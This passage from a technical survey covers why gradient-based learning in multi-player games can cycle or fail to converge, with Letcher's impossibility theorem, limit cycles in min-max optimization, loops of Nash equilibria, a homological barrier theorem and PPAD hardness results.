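S has the eigenvalue 1 + b once and 1 − b/2 twice, so the origin is SOS when b is below 2. At b = 2 the complex pair lies on the imaginary axis, and the origin is no longer SOS, although the quartic terms still make it attracting. When b is above 2, the origin is a strict saddle and the game has no SOS equilibrium.

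The quartic terms also stop the players from running away. When b is above 2,

d/dt (½|x|²) = −xᵀSx − Σx_i⁴ ≤ (b/2 − 1)|x|² − |x|⁴/3,

which is negative once |x|² exceeds 3(b/2 − 1). The players therefore end up in a bounded region whose only rest point is a saddle. Players who start with three equal numbers keep them equal and converge to the origin. From every other start the flow never settles, because that line contains all the starting points that lead to the saddle.

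*Degradation rate uniformity determines success of oscillations in repressive feedback regulatory networks* (2018) applies a 1990 theorem by Mallet-Paret and Smith on feedback loops to a ring of components that repress one another, with the same structure as this game. If the loop has a negative total effect and a single rest point with det J > 0, every bounded path converges to that point or to a cycle. Here det J = 1 + b³, so almost every path approaches a cycle.

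At b = 3, each number swings between about −0.8 and 0.8, a third of a lap apart from the others. Each player's loss averages about −0.29 over a lap, compared with 0 at the equilibrium, so the players are better off cycling. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) also reports that payoffs in Jordan's game can be much better on the cycle than at the equilibrium.

### Games with nowhere acceptable to stop

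Gradient play with equal learning rates fails in the ring game, but other rules can succeed. At b = 3, gradient play converges to the origin from nearby if one player's learning rate is less than about 0.088 times that of the other two. Symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = 1 also converges to the origin from nearby. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) asked whether any single rule could converge in every game.

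Letcher calls a rule reasonable if it stops only at zeros of ξ and, with suitable settings such as a small enough step size, avoids strict maxima from almost every start in any bounded region. A strict maximum is a zero of ξ where S is negative definite, so any small move by a single player lowers that player's loss. The two conditions are weak, since a reasonable rule may still converge to a saddle or a non-Nash attractor.

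Letcher then builds a game with losses

f₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + q and f₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − q,

where q = ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)). Both losses go to infinity as the joint choice moves away in any direction. A single loss with that property always has a minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a zero of its gradient under mild conditions. With two losses, nothing forces the gradients to vanish together at a good point. The only zero of ξ in this game is the origin, where J = [[−1, 1], [−1, −1]], and this is a strict maximum.

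Any rule must therefore do one of four things:

- diverge, so that both players' losses become infinite;
- converge to the strict maximum, which a reasonable rule avoids;
- converge to a point where some player's gradient isn't zero, which a reasonable rule also avoids;
- stay bounded without ever converging.

Letcher calls the last outcome cycling, although the path need not be a closed loop. The methods he tested, including extragradient, consensus optimisation, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping, cycled in all 1,000 runs with a step size of 0.01.

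The game has no local Nash equilibrium for the rules to miss, because any such point would be a zero of ξ. The theorem shows that some games have no satisfactory outcome, and that a rule guaranteed to converge would have to converge to an unsatisfactory point in those games.

A simpler zero-sum game gives the same behaviour. Player 1's loss is

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

and player 2's is its negative. Along the flow, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴. This is positive inside the circle of radius 1, except at the origin, and negative outside the circle of radius √2. The players are driven into the ring between the two circles, which contains no zero of ξ, so they go round it forever. Letcher proves that all the methods he tested also fail to converge in this game from almost every start if their steps are small enough.

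Such a rule therefore cannot have a measure of progress, meaning a continuous function, bounded below, that decreases at every step until the rule stops. If it had one, the players' bounded path would have to approach a point where the rule stops.

### An SOS equilibrium with a tiny basin

Reasonable rules can fail to converge even when a game has an SOS equilibrium. Letcher modifies the first game inside a small disc so that the origin becomes an SOS equilibrium and remains the only zero of ξ. For any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points, the disc can be made small enough that a reasonable rule cycles or diverges with probability as close to 1 as desired.

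The players' gradients jump at the edge of Letcher's disc, so the modified game isn't differentiable everywhere. A smooth game shows the same effect under the gradient flow. Let the losses be h(r²) + xy and h(r²) − xy, where r² = x² + y² and

h(s) = s/2 − (1 + 1/σ²)s²/4 + s³/(6σ²)

for some σ between 0 and 1. The distance from the origin then follows

r′ = −r(1 − r²/σ²)(1 − r²).

Players who start less than σ from the origin converge to it, and those who start more than σ away approach a cycle of radius 1. At the origin J = [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and S is the identity, whatever σ is. With σ = 0.1, only 1% of starting points in the unit disc lead to the equilibrium. The eigenvalues at an equilibrium therefore give no information about the size of its basin. The guaranteed radius 2μ/L shrinks as σ falls because L, the rate at which J changes, grows.

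### Attractors without a stationary point

Letcher's theorem concerns a rule's starting points and settings. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) studies where noisy learners with shrinking step sizes end up in unconstrained two-player zero-sum games.

The analysis covers gradient play, extragradient, optimistic gradient methods, rules that estimate gradients from observed losses, and versions in which the players take turns. In the long run, all of these follow the same gradient flow. For example, extragradient's trial step shrinks along with the step size, so the difference between extragradient and gradient play vanishes.

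Learners that take small steps and start near any attractor of the flow, whether a point or a cycle, converge to it with high probability. The first-order methods also avoid unstable points and cycles, under noise conditions like those Mazumdar and colleagues used for gradient play.

One of Hsieh and colleagues' examples is an almost bilinear game. Player 1 minimises, and player 2 maximises,

xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

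for some small ε > 0. The only zero of ξ is the origin, which repels the flow. Half the squared distance from it changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). When ε is small, the players move almost in circles, and over a lap of radius r the average of y² is r²/2 and that of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The two are equal when r² = 4/3. Inside that radius the players drift outwards, and beyond it they drift inwards, so a cycle near it attracts them. Extragradient solves the game xy, but with shrinking steps it ends on this cycle however small ε is.

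This result depends on the step size shrinking over time. With a fixed step size g, extragradient moves the players towards the origin at a rate proportional to g², while the perturbation moves them away at a rate proportional to gε. If g is clearly larger than ε, the players converge to the origin. With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.1, their distance to it falls by about 0.4% per step. But the origin isn't a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 could gain by leaving it.

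In another example, an unstable cycle surrounds an attracting point near (0.08, 0.41), and a stable cycle lies farther out. Learners that start outside the unstable cycle almost never cross it, and noise can push out those that start inside. Hsieh and colleagues describe the point as the desirable solution that existing algorithms miss, but it is a non-Nash attractor, because the curvature of player 2's loss in its own variable is about −0.37 there.

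Whether such cycles explain the difficulties of training large networks is unclear. Both Letcher and Hsieh and colleagues leave that question open.

### A finite game with a loop of equilibria

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, at least in mixed strategies, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes a finite game in which no learning rule of a broad class is guaranteed to converge to one. Unlike Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on uncoupled rules, this result also covers rules that let each player use the other's payoffs.

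They require the rule to be continuous and deterministic, and to leave the players where they are at every Nash equilibrium. They call it Nash convergent if some continuous function V falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. Their game has these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
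|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The action pairs (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1) are all equilibria. Each differs from the next in one player's action, and that player is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of those two actions also gives an equilibrium. The equilibria form a closed loop with six edges. Milionis and colleagues prove that no rule is Nash convergent in this game.

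The theorem doesn't exclude every kind of convergence. Suppose the players move on a disc with velocity (0, 1 − x² − y²). Every point of the boundary circle is at rest, and every path from inside rises to the upper half of the circle. Yet no suitable V exists, because V would have to be constant on the circle and also fall along the paths that run from just above the lower half to the upper half. The rest points on the lower half aren't stable, since any inward push, however small, sends the players across the disc.

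The loop depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no finite game has. In a game without such ties, a Nash-convergent rule exists. It moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount the players could gain by deviating. Milionis and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for approximate equilibria, at which no player can gain more than a fixed amount by deviating. This result holds for a set of games with positive volume, but it covers only rules that have every approximate equilibrium as a rest point, which is a strong requirement.

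### The homological barrier

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, turned this into a general theorem in November 2026. Let K be the space of joint choices, closed, bounded and contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Let A be the target set of equilibria. If A has a hole, as a loop does, no continuous deterministic rule can do both of the following:

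- keep every point of A fixed;
- bring all of K into any given neighbourhood of A within some finite number of steps.

The proof is easiest to picture when A is a loop. Since K is contractible, a disc inside K can fill the loop. If the rule eventually moved all of K into a thin tube around the loop, it would carry the disc into the tube but leave the disc's edge in place, because every point of the loop is fixed. The moved disc would then fill the loop without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the tube has the same hole as the loop. Soleymani and colleagues express this argument in cohomology, an algebraic way of detecting holes, so that it covers holes of any dimension. The argument still holds if the step size varies from round to round. It also holds for players with a finite memory if the target set in the enlarged space still has the hole.

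Their main example is a quadratic zero-sum game in which each player chooses a point in the cube [0, 1]³. Let

φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂.

Player 1's loss is −φ(x) − ½|x − y|², and player 2's is its negative. Player 2 minimises its loss by matching player 1, so y = x at any equilibrium. The gradient of the distance term is then zero, so player 1's first-order condition is the same as for maximising φ over the cube.

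The solutions are the centre of the cube and six of its edges, which run from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) back to the start. On the first edge, for instance, the slope of φ at (t, 0, 0) is (0, t − 1, −t). Its component along the edge is zero and the other two are never positive, so no move into the cube raises φ to first order. The edges form a loop, so the barrier applies. It also applies to approximate equilibria and to all quadratic zero-sum games close enough to this one.

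These are first-order equilibria, where no player can lower its loss to first order, but none of them is a local Nash equilibrium. Since φ is zero all along the loop, player 1 can lower its loss by s²/2 by moving a distance s along its edge while player 2 stays put. At the centre, player 1's own Hessian also has negative eigenvalues. So a rule that fails to attract players to this whole set has not failed to find a Nash equilibrium. In Milionis and colleagues' game, by contrast, the loop consists of true equilibria.

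Learning can also succeed where the barrier applies. If a single player minimises −φ on the cube, the stationary points are the same loop and centre, and gradient descent with small steps reaches one of them from every start. But the centre is a saddle, and gradient descent from some points very close to it moves away to the loop, so the set of all stationary points isn't stable.

The theorem does not apply to several kinds of rules. A random rule can jump to new points until it finds an approximate equilibrium, and a discontinuous rule can break apart the disc used in the proof. A rule can also move players along the set of equilibria instead of keeping each one fixed. Finally, a rule can aim at a single chosen equilibrium, since one point has no hole, but someone has to find that equilibrium first, which may be hard.

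### Hardness of computation

The topological results apply even to players with unlimited computing power. Computational hardness results concern how long any algorithm needs to find an equilibrium, whether or not it resembles learning. Many of them involve PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in PPAD, and nobody has found one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player finite game is PPAD-complete, which means that it is PPAD-hard and belongs to PPAD.

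A 2021 proof that min-max problems are PPAD-hard needed constraints that link the players' choices. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed that requirement in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showing that the problem is hard even when each player independently chooses numbers between 0 and 1. Later work that year extended the result to quadratic losses. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that the problem is hard for CLS, a subclass of PPAD, even in two dimensions.

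Gradient learners face a more direct limit, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that an algorithm that uses only the losses and gradients at the points it queries may need a number of queries exponential in 1/ε or in the dimension to find an ε-approximate first-order point.

Some other lower bounds relied on the hypothesis that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, including the one in Braverman, Ko and Weinstein's *Approximating the Best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-Time Breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2015). OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that a weaker hypothesis is still plausible and can support many such bounds in a slightly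 weaker form. The PPAD-hardness results don't rely on the refuted hypothesis. Other bounds for approximate equilibria rest on a separate conjecture about PPAD, as *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) explains, and the refutation doesn't settle that conjecture.

PPAD-hardness alone doesn't rule out a learning rule that converges in every finite game, because each step could be easy to compute while the number of steps grows exponentially. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that some finite games have no convergent rule whose steps are fast to compute, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

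They prove the conjecture for the rule that heads straight for one equilibrium. A single step of that rule determines a line that contains the equilibrium. The line crosses only a limited number of faces of the strategy space, and an algorithm can check each face for an equilibrium by solving linear equations. Computing one step is therefore as hard as finding the equilibrium. They also prove that if a rule had both steps that can be computed quickly and a quickly computed function that always decreases until the players reach an equilibrium, PPAD would equal CLS, which most researchers doubt.

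The general conjecture is still open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may be hard to prove. They consider a prover who asks a hypothetical rule for its next step at points of the prover's choice and tries to deduce an equilibrium from the answers. An adversary can answer every question with a tiny step that the prover could have computed alone. After any polynomial number of questions, the adversary can still extend those answers to a rule that converges from every starting point. Unless PPAD is easy, the answers therefore don't help the prover find an equilibrium, so a proof of the conjecture would have to use more than a rule's answers at a limited number of points.
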